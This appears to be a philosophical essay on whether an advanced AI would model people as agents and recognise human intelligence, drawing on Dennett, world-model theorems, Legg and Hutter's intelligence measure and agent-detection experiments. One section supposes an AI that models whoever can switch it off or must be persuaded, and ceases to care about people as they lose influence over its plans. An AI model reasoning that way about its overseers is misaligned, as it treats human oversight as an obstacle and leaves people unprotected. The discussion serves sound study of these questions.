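In Dennett's other example, a human and a Martian compete to predict what will happen after they watch Mrs. Gardner answer the phone in her kitchen. From what she says, her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after tracing a huge number of physical interactions, including the car slowing at an intersection five miles away to avoid a crash. The human knows nothing about the intersection, so the human's success would look like magic to the Martian.

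An audience member in Oxford pointed out that the Martian needn't be surprised. If its calculations covered the human as well, it would already have predicted what the human would say. Dennett answered that the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism so cut off from the relevant events could produce a true sentence about them.

McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, defend belief-like and goal-like descriptions of some physical systems, but they think Dennett's Martian argument for such descriptions is weak. In the section *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, they replace Mr. Gardner with a rock. A person looks at a rugged slope, sees nothing that could stop a rolling rock, and predicts that it will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian that could only calculate forward from each moment to the next would find this as miraculous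 as the prediction about Mr. Gardner, because the person doesn't know the exact shape of the rock or the ground, but nobody thinks the rock has beliefs. The Martian lacks the ability to reason from where something will end up to what must happen on the way, and it could gain that ability without gaining any concept of belief.

The rock example refutes the claim that the Martian's bafflement shows it lacks the concept of belief. But the Martian still needed more effort than the human to make the prediction. The human needed one side of a phone call, while the Martian needed the position and speed of every car for miles around.

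### Whether having beliefs depends on the observer

Ten years later, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave a fuller answer to the charge that beliefs exist only for some observers. Listing every dot in a grid of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form black and white bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The Martians' ability to predict the stockbroker without attributing beliefs to him is then irrelevant, because the short description of him exists even if they never use it.

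The definition still leaves observers free to choose among real patterns. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dots in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts frequent mistakes, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer, and both can get rich. Dennett thinks the same could happen when two people interpret someone's behavior. They could attribute different beliefs to her, disagree about what she will do at a critical moment, and still have equally good records in the long run. How well each interpretation predicts is an objective fact, but that fact doesn't require an observer to use either one.

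In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) argues that no test can separate real patterns from spurious ones. Anyone can subtract any pattern they like from a set of measurements and be left with a remainder. Compression doesn't show which choice is correct, he argues, because different background causes can make another pattern the most economical one while the original cause is still at work. Since something in the world produced every part of the data, he concludes that if any pattern is real, they all are. Human agency would then be real, but Martians who overlooked it would be in the same position as humans, who overlook countless patterns every day. An observer making predictions would still have to be selective, because very few of those patterns would be useful to it.

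McAllister also rejects a restriction that the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross place on real patterns. They dismiss a pattern as redundant only if some physically possible device could make the same predictions from a more economical one, so Martians that physics rules out couldn't make human beliefs redundant. McAllister objects that philosophers can't rely on current physics to decide which patterns are real if patterns are supposed to be the evidence for what the world contains. He may be right about a general theory of what exists, but the restriction is the right one for predicting how an AI would see people, because any actual AI will be a physically possible device.

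### Why the Martians must already have the concept

Dennett noticed a flaw in his own story about the contest. A Martian who competes against a human is already treating the human as someone who has beliefs about what will happen and wants to win. Dennett considered fixing this by having the human learn Martian and compete in disguise, but he thought the flaw showed something more important, which is that intelligent beings can't avoid taking the intentional stance toward themselves and each other. A Martian that wants to learn what another Martian knows has to treat the other as knowing things.

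This argument is partly true by definition. Dennett considered "marvelous, nifty, invulnerable entities" that never observe, predict or communicate, and said he couldn't see why anyone would call them intelligent. A solitary AI is a harder case, because it might observe and predict extremely well without talking to an equal. It might still need the concept of an agent to describe itself. No mind can predict itself by simulating each of its own particles, because the simulation would run inside it and would have to include a simulation of the simulation, and so on. It needs a shorter description. "I am trying to do this because I think that" is an obvious candidate, although for some purposes a list of its planned actions might be enough.

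Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that such a mind would recognize humans as agents. Dennett allows that the Martians might fail to recognize people as believers, and insists only that they couldn't "lack the requisite concepts". Engineers treat one another as having beliefs, but when they repair a thermostat they think about the wiring, because understanding the wiring is enough to fix it. A mind far more capable than a human one could likewise treat its equals as agents while treating people as physical systems. Whether it would depends on whether physics is the easier way for it to predict people.

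### Limited computing power and partial data

For any AI that could be built, predicting people by physics would be much harder than treating them as agents. Dennett's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose squares switch on and off by a fixed rule. In principle, someone could arrange the squares into a working computer that plays chess. Working out the computer's best move would then be a far easier way to predict its next move than applying the rule to a few trillion squares through a few hundred thousand steps. Dennett thinks that predicting that a person will duck to avoid a brick takes less work by just as wide a margin, because the physical method would require following the light from the brick to the eye and then tracing the signals through the nervous system.

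The Game of Life is also unusually easy to predict by physics, because it has one rule and no randomness, and every square is visible. A human body, by contrast, contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. Recording a single bit about each one would take nearly a billion billion gigabytes, before any calculation began.

A real AI will also have incomplete data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) states that the true state of an environment is usually hidden, so acting competently requires beliefs about that state and a way to update them. Around people, some of the most useful hidden facts are what they know and what they are trying to do. A microphone in Mrs. Gardner's kitchen could reveal both, but not the position of every car on her husband's route. The prediction that he will bring wine also holds despite small errors in the data, because he can get home by several roads.

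Predictions of this kind can be chained together. During the Cold War, Dennett imagined the US secretary of state announcing that he was a paid agent of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Although nobody could have predicted the announcement, anyone could predict much of what would follow. The president would meet the cabinet and suspend the secretary, reporters would write about the news conference, editors would comment on it, and readers would write to the editors. Dennett doubted that any practical extension of physics or biology could predict such a sequence.

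An AI might also predict people without using exact physics or the intentional stance, by learning statistical shortcuts that mention neither particles nor beliefs. For example, it might learn that a car often pulls into the drive after a call to the kitchen at five. These shortcuts work until something unusual happens. If Mrs. Gardner tells her husband that the bridge is closed, an AI that keeps track of what he now knows can predict that he will take another road. An AI with only the shortcut would first need to observe many calls about closed bridges. A statistical system that coped with enough unusual cases would probably have to carry information about what the husband knows and wants, even if nobody had designed it to represent beliefs.

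### What a capable agent must know about its environment

An AI that has to predict people therefore has a good reason to model them as agents. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) addresses whether a capable agent has to predict its environment at all. It proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, meaning a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. Someone could recover those estimates just by giving the agent goals and watching its choices.

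The proof makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It always has at least two actions to choose from.
- The probabilities linking actions to results don't change over time.
- The agent can see the whole state of the environment, and it doesn't choose at random.
- For goals of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.5, for example, it succeeds at least half as often as a perfect agent would.

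Choices can reveal a model. Suppose a delivery robot rings a doorbell ten times, and each ring has a 70 percent chance of bringing someone to the door. A researcher gives the robot a goal that it can meet by first turning left or right. If it turns left, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and if it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. When r is 6, a good robot turns right, because the chance of more than six openings is 65 percent. When r is 7, it turns left, because the chance of at most seven is 62 percent. The researcher can infer from the switch at 7 that the robot's choices reflect an opening rate of about seven in ten, even if no such number is visible in its software.

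If P is the true probability of some result and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, the error is limited by:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent succeeds half as often as a perfect one at goals of 101 steps, its model's estimate of an outcome with a true probability of 0.5 is off by at most 0.1. For goals of 1,001 steps, the error is at most about 0.03. Even a fairly unreliable agent must therefore have an accurate model if it can handle long enough tasks. Rare events are an exception. If the true probability is 0.001, the same agent at 101 steps could be off by about 0.006, six times the probability itself, so it might know almost nothing about how often the event happens.

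Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the last assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average, and more so for agents that could handle longer goals. But the team also proved that an agent pursuing only immediate results can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

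*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment, as long as δ is below 0.5. The extension covers goals about the true state of the world, but an agent whose goals concern only what it observes may not need to know what lies behind its observations. The proof for partly hidden environments also lets the agent wander at random for an unlimited time, and Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if that time were limited.

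Neither result shows which concepts an agent will use. The delivery robot has an accurate model of the door but may have no idea that a person is behind it. Richens and colleagues claim to have proved only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent plans with it or knows anything in a deeper sense. However, the assumption that probabilities stay fixed makes the person relevant, because someone who has answered the door ten times for nothing will stop answering. To keep the probabilities fixed, the description of the environment has to include what the person remembers and expects, and a model with those features starts to look like a model of an agent.

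### When individuals are worth modeling

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that a model need only "capture selected properties relevant to its intended purpose". For many purposes, a model might not need to represent individual people.

Suppose, for example, that 10,000 people each decide independently whether to drive across a bridge on a given morning, with a 30 percent chance that they will. On average 3,000 will cross, and on about 95 percent of mornings the number will be within 92 of that. An AI that manages the bridge could predict the traffic to within about 3 percent without knowing who the drivers were. It could carry out long plans to close lanes, clear queues and schedule repairs using a world model whose states record only the number of cars, and this model would meet the requirement of Richens and colleagues' theorem.

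Scientists make the same kind of choice about what to leave out. McAllister describes how oceanographers find several patterns in one set of sea-height measurements. The Earth's rotation makes the sea bulge by about 20 kilometers at the equator, uneven gravity leaves it some 150 meters higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, and local conditions make its height differ by 0.2 meters between the two ends of the Panama Canal. Someone studying the bulge can treat the rest as noise. A mind that wanted to forecast a city's electricity demand could treat each resident's habits as noise too.

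Dennett borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, who noted that an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants. The anteater doesn't need to track individuals, because it doesn't matter which ants it eats. An AI could similarly track the few people who supervise it as individuals and average over everyone else.

A crowd-level model can still treat people as agents. It might predict that a toll will reduce traffic because drivers want to save money, without representing any actual driver. It may even need this kind of reasoning, because the calculation for the bridge assumed that people decide independently. If a rumor spreads that the bridge is unsafe, thousands of drivers may avoid it on the same morning. Predicting this requires some idea of what drivers believe and want, because past traffic counts would not help, but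 a model of a typical driver would be enough. An AI that used one would recognize that humans in general are agents without recognizing any particular person as one.

An individual is worth modeling when an outcome depends on what that person does. The AI that manages the bridge has little reason to model what any one driver is thinking, but it has a strong reason to model the engineer who can order the bridge closed. It also has a strong reason to model anyone who can switch it off and anyone it has to persuade or work with.

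These reasons could weaken as people lose influence over what happens. If software took over the decision to close the bridge, the engineer would matter no more than any other driver. If driverless trucks then replaced most of the cars, even human drivers as a group would have little effect on the traffic. The theorem's limit on errors allows for this, since an agent can be good at long tasks and still know little about rare events. If people rarely changed the outcome of its plans, its competence would not be evidence that it understood them.

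The effort needed to model people would probably fall as well. A mind with enormous computing power might be able to keep a detailed model of every person on Earth with little effort, so even a slight benefit could justify it. People could also remain hard to ignore for a long time, because a few of them acting together can sabotage a power line or build a rival AI. It is hard to predict whether the effort or the benefit would fall faster.

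An AI's goals could also make individuals matter to it regardless of their influence. If one of its goals is to keep Mrs. Gardner healthy, its model has to include her, even if nothing she does affects its other goals. But the AI would then be modeling her because it already had that goal, so the need to model her couldn't explain how it came to care about her.

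## Whether human intelligence would register as intelligence

A mind could model people as agents without thinking them intelligent, as a gardener does with slugs. In *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans as intelligent*, Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022) argue that a mind superior to ours might see no intelligence in humans at all.

They begin with reasoning that they accept. Aliens who reached Earth would have built vehicles for crossing between stars, which people can't do, so the visitors would be more intelligent than people. Szocik and Abylkasymova then question two assumptions that often follow:

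1. A greater intelligence contains human intelligence, perhaps as an earlier stage of its own development, so it must be able to understand people.
2. It must at least be able to recognize people as intelligent, whether or not it understands how they think.

They ask readers to imagine that both are false. The visitors would then see cities, radio signals, equations and paintings but would not recognize any of them as the work of intelligent beings.

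Szocik and Abylkasymova's main analogy is with fish. People assume that fish are much less intelligent than humans, but fish might be just as intelligent on a scale that no human has thought to use. Szocik and Abylkasymova admit that the analogy is imperfect, because a human brain can support some abilities that people consider essential to intelligence and a fish's brain can't. They answer that the visitors might consider other abilities essential, and human brains might be just as unable to support those.

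They also give reasons why alien minds might differ so much. On their account, intelligence makes up for humans' lack of claws, armor or other natural defenses, so a species with better defenses might solve the same problems without anything like human thought. They add the idea from feminist philosophy that what people know depends partly on their place in society. Beings with a very different society might therefore have knowledge that isn't simply a more advanced form of human science.

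They think people might be safer if alien visitors did not recognize them as intelligent. According to what they call the Black Forest theory, every intelligent species tries to exterminate the others because it fears that they are planning the same. Visitors who saw no intelligence here would have nothing to fear. If they valued life in general, they might avoid harming life on Earth, as space agencies avoid contaminating places that may hold traces of life.

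Extraterrestrial visitors who didn't value life might kill people by accident when they landed, noticing them no more than a driver notices insects on the road. They might also destroy all life on Earth to keep it from evolving into a rival. Szocik and Abylkasymova therefore advise humanity to avoid detection. Going unrecognized as intelligent helps only if the main danger is that the visitors would fear humans. If they wanted the land, they would see no one to negotiate with.

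### From a possibility to a likelihood

Szocik and Abylkasymova claim in their title that alien intelligence can't recognize humans, but their arguments show only that it might not. They stress that nobody knows how alien minds or societies might have developed, which is an equally good reason to avoid assuming either that aliens would recognize us or that they wouldn't. To show that failure is likely, they would need to explain why most minds capable of interstellar travel would miss human intelligence.

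This is difficult for the visitors because they have built a spacecraft. They must know a good deal about materials, energy and navigation, and claws or armor would not have helped them build it. They would presumably know that rockets have to be designed and built. They might not call the ability to do this "intelligence", but they would have some reason to put their own engineers and Earth's in the same category.

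Calling the visitors superior is also a problem, because one mind can be more intelligent than another only if some scale applies to both. Minsky made a related point. When his imaginary critic asked whether storms and streams might be intelligent in some other way, he replied that it makes no sense to use the same word without saying what the similarity is.

The fish analogy supports a milder conclusion, that a superior mind that studied people would probably find abilities in them but might still think little of those abilities. A Gizmodo article on the researcher Denise Herzing's scheme for comparing nonhuman intelligences lists fish among the animals that show numerical competence, along with mammals, birds and amphibians. People could learn this without fish building anything, but only because somebody was curious enough to test them.

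An AI would also have evidence of human intelligence that alien visitors would lack, because humans built it, or built the systems that built it, and it could read their notes.

### Shared mathematics and signals with no natural explanation

People who send messages to other stars assume that the recipients will share some of their ideas. The Cosmic Call, a 23-page radio message, covers numerals, arithmetic, exponents, algebra and geometry before chemistry. *A message to the aliens, part 23/23 (wat)* (2015) lists page 15 as the first page devoted to the human body. Szocik and Abylkasymova reject the assumption behind this order, because they think a mind's biology and culture could shape even its mathematics.

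Minsky would reply that arithmetic is too rigid to vary. He suggests trying to invent a number system that leaves out 4. If two plus two is now 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. After enough repairs, the new system turns out to be ordinary arithmetic with different names for the numbers. If he is right, culture can affect whether a mind counts and how it writes its numbers, but any mind that counts will agree with humans about the results.

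Even so, the recipients would have to recognize the message as a message. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) relies on physics to identify such signals. Natural radio sources spread their energy over many frequencies, while a transmitter can concentrate it in a very narrow band. Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022) conclude in *The Case for Technosignatures* that a signal about one hertz wide can come only from technology. An observer could reach that conclusion by knowing what stars and planets emit, without knowing anything about the sender.

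Scientists have tested whether a spacecraft could detect life on Earth. Scientific American's *How Would We Know There's Life on Earth?* recounts how the astronomer Carl Sagan persuaded NASA to point the Galileo spacecraft's instruments at the planet when it passed 960 kilometers above the surface in December 1990, on its way to Jupiter. Galileo detected steady narrowband signals, which the researchers attributed to a technological civilization.

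Some of these signals could be detectable from very far away. Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated how far off a civilization with humanity's current and planned instruments could be and still detect them:

| Source on or from Earth | Greatest distance (light-years) |
|---|---|
| Radar used to study planets and asteroids | 12,000 |
| NASA's transmissions to distant spacecraft | 65 |
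| Mobile phone networks | 4 |
| A transmitter like the one on the Voyager probes | 0.97 |

The radar and NASA signals haven't had time to travel that far yet.

Other signs of technology are harder to interpret. Many natural phenomena look like waste heat from industry. Sheikh and colleagues call chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators, a nearly unambiguous sign, because nature makes very little of them. But *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) warns that a mixture of natural gases might look similar through a telescope. Wright and colleagues add that astronomers could mistake an unexpected sign of technology for a strange natural phenomenon. An alien astronomer could make the same mistake about Earth.

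These methods also detect transmitters and factories, which people have had for only a small part of their history. The Conversation points out that the same flyby at any time before the twentieth century would have found no definitive evidence of a civilization. People were just as intelligent then, so some researchers also propose looking for "noosignatures", which Universe Today describes as structured traces that a mind leaves on a medium, such as stone tools, buildings or complex animal calls. But Wolfram Science notes that archaeologists often struggle to tell whether someone shaped a rock or it formed naturally.

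Most of these difficulties come from distance or the passage of time. A mind on Earth today wouldn't have to guess whether a tool had a maker, because it could watch someone make one.

A highly capable AI might deny that toolmaking was anything special. Wolfram argues in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* that the weather also carries out sophisticated computations, so in a sense alien intelligence is all around us. An AI that measured intelligence by computation alone might see little difference between a person and a thunderstorm. Wolfram says the storm lacks any obvious purpose. A measure that distinguished people from storms would therefore have to take goals into account.

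### A measure of intelligence for any agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed the most general measure of this kind. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's intelligence. The other terms are:

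- **π** is the agent, represented as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- **μ** is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a puzzle, a game or a job. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward can't exceed 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
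- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment, set in the same way as in Solomonoff's method for weighing programs.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they consider Occam's razor part of intelligence. If an IQ test includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence.

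The measure favors breadth. Deep Blue, IBM's top-level chess computer, gets a very low score because it can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well would score higher. The highest score goes to AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every possible environment and always chooses the action with the best expected result. Nobody can build it, because no procedure can calculate K.

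Legg and Hutter were unsure how well humans would score on their measure of intelligence. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from the human senses. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might score at least as well as a person.

Suppose, for example, that there were only two environments. In one, the agent earns rewards by predicting digits that follow an arithmetic rule. In the other, it earns them by judging from people's faces who is angry. A person expects a reward of 0.3 for the digits and 0.9 for the faces, while a small learning program expects 0.8 and 0.1. If the shortest description of the digits task is 3 bits long and that of the faces task is 6, their weights are 1/8 and 1/64:

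- Person: 0.3 × 1/8 + 0.9 × 1/64 = 0.052
- Program: 0.8 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/64 = 0.102

The program scores about twice as high. The person is far better with faces, but that task has too little weight to make up the difference. With realistic numbers the imbalance can be much greater. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones.

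### How a different reference machine can reverse the ranking

The descriptions in this example were 3 and 6 bits long only because of the computer that ran them. Another computer might have a built-in instruction for facial expressions, much as ordinary ones have instructions for addition. On that machine, the faces task might take 2 bits to describe and the digits task 5. The weights would then be 1/4 and 1/32:

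| | Reward for digits | Reward for faces | Score on first machine | Score on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.052 | 0.234 |
| Program | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.050 |

The person now scores more than four times as high as the program, although neither has changed in any way.

A theorem limits how much the choice of machine can matter. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines can lengthen a description by no more than the length of the translator. A few extra bits make little difference to a very long description, but here each bit doubles or halves a weight, so a change of 20 bits can multiply a weight by about a million.

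*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's intelligence score can depend on the weight given to each environment. An environment could have two buttons, where the first press permanently determines whether the agent gets full reward or none. If this environment has 99.9 percent of the total weight, every agent that presses the good button first scores above 0.999, and every agent that presses the other first scores below 0.001, regardless of their other abilities.

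Leike and Hutter used this kind of environment to rig the measure against AIXI itself. For any version of AIXI, some reference machine gives heavy weight to an environment that punishes AIXI's first move, so AIXI scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. With a related method, they could give a nearly top score to any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing. They concluded that the score, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

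They agree that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. One attempt judged machines by how easily they could imitate one another, but it had no stable answer. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a trusted one, but then someone has to choose the trusted one. A human programmer would probably call the machine with the built-in instruction for faces contrived, though a mind that had evolved to read faces might disagree.

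Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that changing the machine could change the ranking. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines being compared were simple. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does better than another in every environment a computer could simulate. However badly an agent does elsewhere, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes its rival. No agent is therefore guaranteed to score higher than another regardless of how the environments are weighted.

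Most of those environments would never come up in practice. If a mind considered only the tasks it was likely to meet, it might do better than people at all of them, and then no weighting could rank people above it. The choice of reference machine would matter more for how that mind ranked people against dogs, ant colonies or simple learning programs. An alien reference machine might therefore make humans stand out less from other things on Earth, but under almost any reasonable one, humans would rank below a far more capable mind.

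The formula still wouldn't give humans a score of zero. Some environments reward an agent no matter what it does, so even an agent that does nothing gets a positive score. The formula can rank agents by intelligence, but it has no cutoff below which an agent isn't intelligent at all.

### Recognized but ranked low

An AI that fails to see human intelligence is different from one that sees it and judges it slight. The first would look at a bridge and not realize that anyone designed it. The second would know that engineers designed the bridge and understand how, but find the work about as impressive as people find a bird's nest.

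Minsky described the second attitude from the human side. He thought speed is what distinguishes intelligence. By his estimate, evolution took a trillion bird-years to discover flight, while people needed hundreds of person-years. He would try to talk to any animal that learned to solve new and hard problems, unless people could solve them trillions of times faster. A mind a trillion times faster than a person would finish a year of human thinking in about 30 microseconds, and if it applied Minsky's rule, it would not try to talk to people.

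Some AI systems already make a mild judgment of this kind. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 language models play a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If everyone else has worked that out, the best guess is 22, and so on down to 0. A lower guess means the player expects more steps of reasoning from the others.

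Kim told each model that it was playing against humans, other AI models, or AI models like itself, and ran 50 trials of each version. Of the 28 models, 21 typically guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans, with a group median of 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. Kim concludes that these models consider themselves the most rational players, followed by other AIs and then humans. The evidence that they rank themselves above other AIs is weaker, since 13 of the 21 had the same median guess against other AIs as against AIs like themselves.

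The models' low estimate of human reasoning was roughly accurate. In experiments, people's guesses tend to cluster around 22 to 33, and 20 is the best guess when the average is 30. The models may have been less accurate about AIs. Some models in the same study usually guessed 22, 33 or even 50 against AI opponents, so a player who expected every AI to choose 0 could easily lose. This was only one game, and the models' training data probably included descriptions of how people play it. But it shows that a system can recognize human reasoning, estimate its depth fairly well, and still rank it below its own.

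A mind far above ours is more likely to find human intelligence unimpressive than to overlook it. Greater ability makes it easier to notice that people solve problems, and a mind that needs to predict individual people has a reason to find out how well they do it. But greater ability also widens the gap between the mind's performance and theirs. Whether less intelligent beings matter less morally is a separate question.

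A good demonstration of human intelligence might change the view of a mind that had overlooked it, but a mind that had already measured it correctly would learn nothing new. The mathematics at the start of the Cosmic Call is an attempt at such a demonstration.

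## How people detect agents and when they fail to

Researchers know far more about how humans recognize agents than about how any other mind does, and much of what they know comes from showing people simple moving shapes. The best-known example is the film from Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move for about two and a half minutes around a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door.

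Heider and Simmel showed the film twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to write down what happened. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" toward the end. The other 33 described the shapes as living beings, usually people, though two saw birds. Nineteen of them told a connected story.

A second group of 36 women was told to treat the shapes as people. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, mean, domineering or something similar. Thirty-three said that the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection, and half explained the fight between the triangles as two men fighting over a woman. The shapes had no faces, so this agreement must have come mainly from how they moved. For example, the small triangle and the disc arrive and leave together, and everyone put them on the same side.

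A third group of 44 watched the film backward. All but two still described human actions, although the questions encouraged this by asking what kind of "person" each shape was, but they agreed much less about the story. One woman saw a prisoner escaping his executioner, and another saw parents arguing over a child. Reversing the film keeps every shape and path but changes what seems to cause what, so the viewers couldn't agree on what the shapes wanted.

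People often cite the film as proof that humans see agents where there are none. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, object that Heider and Simmel deliberately made the shapes move like agents, and that only living things and imitations of them move that way. On this view, the women made no mistake, because they were describing what they thought the filmmakers meant to portray, much as an audience describes a puppet show.

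### Which movements look alive

Szego (2009) found that people judge faster shapes to be more alive, even when the difference in speed is an illusion. This does not hold for objects that seem to fall or rise, which suggests that people make some allowance for gravity.

Direction also affects how well people detect a chase. In *The Psychophysics of Chasing* (2009), Gao, Newman and Scholl had people look for one disc, the "wolf", chasing another, the "sheep", among similar discs that moved at random. They varied how far the wolf could stray from the direct line to the sheep. People were good at spotting a wolf that headed straight for the sheep, but became much worse as it strayed further. Arrow-shaped wolves were also easier to spot when they pointed at the sheep.

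A wolf that strays a little is still dangerous. If it is equally likely to head in any direction within 30 degrees on either side of the direct line to the sheep, it closes in about 95 percent as fast as a wolf that heads straight there. With a range of 90 degrees on either side, it closes in about 64 percent as fast. When people steered the sheep themselves, they had the most trouble escaping wolves that strayed by a moderate amount, because these wolves chased effectively without appearing to chase. People therefore miss some real pursuits even when all the evidence is on the screen.

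Finding a chase also takes effort. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* reports experiments in which each extra object on the screen slowed people's search for a chase about twice as much as it slowed their search for objects of the same color. Lines between shapes can make a chase even harder to detect. In *The 'Units' of Perceived Animacy*, Van Buren, Gao and Scholl (2016) joined discs together to test whether people see only separate objects as alive, and concluded that chase detection depends on whole objects. Tang, Xu and colleagues point out that people do better outside the laboratory. Someone who sees a leashed dog lunging after a cat can tell what the dog is doing, even though the leash keeps pulling it off course.

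### What infants expect

Adults might see agents in moving shapes only because they have spent decades watching people. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested infants instead. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, describes how this experiment and a follow-up worked:

1. Infants repeatedly watched a ball jump over an obstacle to reach another ball.
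2. The researchers removed the obstacle.
3. The infants then saw the first ball either make the same jump as before or go straight to the other ball.

Infants aged 9 and 12 months looked longer at the familiar jump, which no longer had a purpose, than at the new straight path. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so if they had learned only how the ball moved, they should have looked longer at the straight path. In another version, the obstacle was behind the ball from the start, so the jump never helped it reach anything. Infants who saw this version showed no sign of expecting the straight path.

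The infants' expectation resembles Kenton and colleagues' causal test, in which an agent changes its behavior when its actions would have different effects. Csibra calls this way of understanding action the teleological stance. An observer who takes it judges whether an action is an efficient way to reach its result in the given surroundings, without attributing beliefs or desires. A mind very different from a human's could use the same method to predict where people will walk.

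Infants treat people in a similar way. When a woman turned on a light by touching it with her forehead, most 14-month-olds later copied her. When her hands were busy holding a blanket around her shoulders, only a minority copied her. The rest seem to have understood that she used her head because she had no free hand.

Csibra argues that infants don't learn this from extensive experience with people. But the experiments can't rule that out, because a nine-month-old has already spent months around people. Some simpler abilities appear earlier. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) note in *I see moving people* that newborn babies and chicks respond to biological motion, the pattern of movement typical of a walking person or animal.

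Objects without faces can also attract this kind of attention. In *Automated Gaze-Contingent Objects Elicit Orientation Following in 8-Month-Old Infants*, Deligianni, Senju and colleagues used an eye tracker to make objects without human features react whenever an infant looked at them. When one of these objects turned to the side, infants tended to look the same way.

### Why evolution might favor false alarms

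Some researchers think that evolution made people too ready to see agents. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie, in *Faces in the Clouds*, gives the example of a dark shape in the woods that could be a bear or a boulder. Mistaking a boulder for a bear does little harm, but the opposite mistake could be fatal. Guthrie mainly wanted to explain why people see human features everywhere. The psychologist Justin Barrett extended the idea to agents of all kinds and proposed a "hyperactive agent detection device", which he thought encouraged belief in ghosts and gods.

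Suppose p is the probability that the shape is a bear, M is the cost of ignoring a bear (a miss), and F is the cost of fleeing from a boulder (a false alarm). Ignoring the shape has an expected cost of p × M, and fleeing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Fleeing is the better choice when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss does 200 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, the walker should flee whenever the chance of a bear is above about 0.5 percent. At a chance of 2 percent, the expected harm is 4 units from ignoring the shape and 0.98 units from fleeing. Fleeing is therefore the better choice at that level, even though there would be no bear 98 times out of 100.

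The answer depends on what the walker stands to lose. *The Agential View of Misfortune* notes that an animal that is too cautious can miss a meal. If the walker is hungry and the shape is next to the only berry bush for miles, the loss from fleeing might be 20.

| Walker | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Flee if the chance of a bear is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well fed | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
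| Hungry, beside the berries | 200 | 20 | 9.1% |
| Safe inside a car | 1 | 1 | 50% |

This calculation shows when to flee but not what to believe, because the well-fed walker can run while thinking that the shape is almost certainly a boulder. Evolution could have produced people who estimate the odds accurately and are quick to run. They would be just as safe, without believing in bears that aren't there. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether people really over-detect agents.

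### The evidence against an overactive detector

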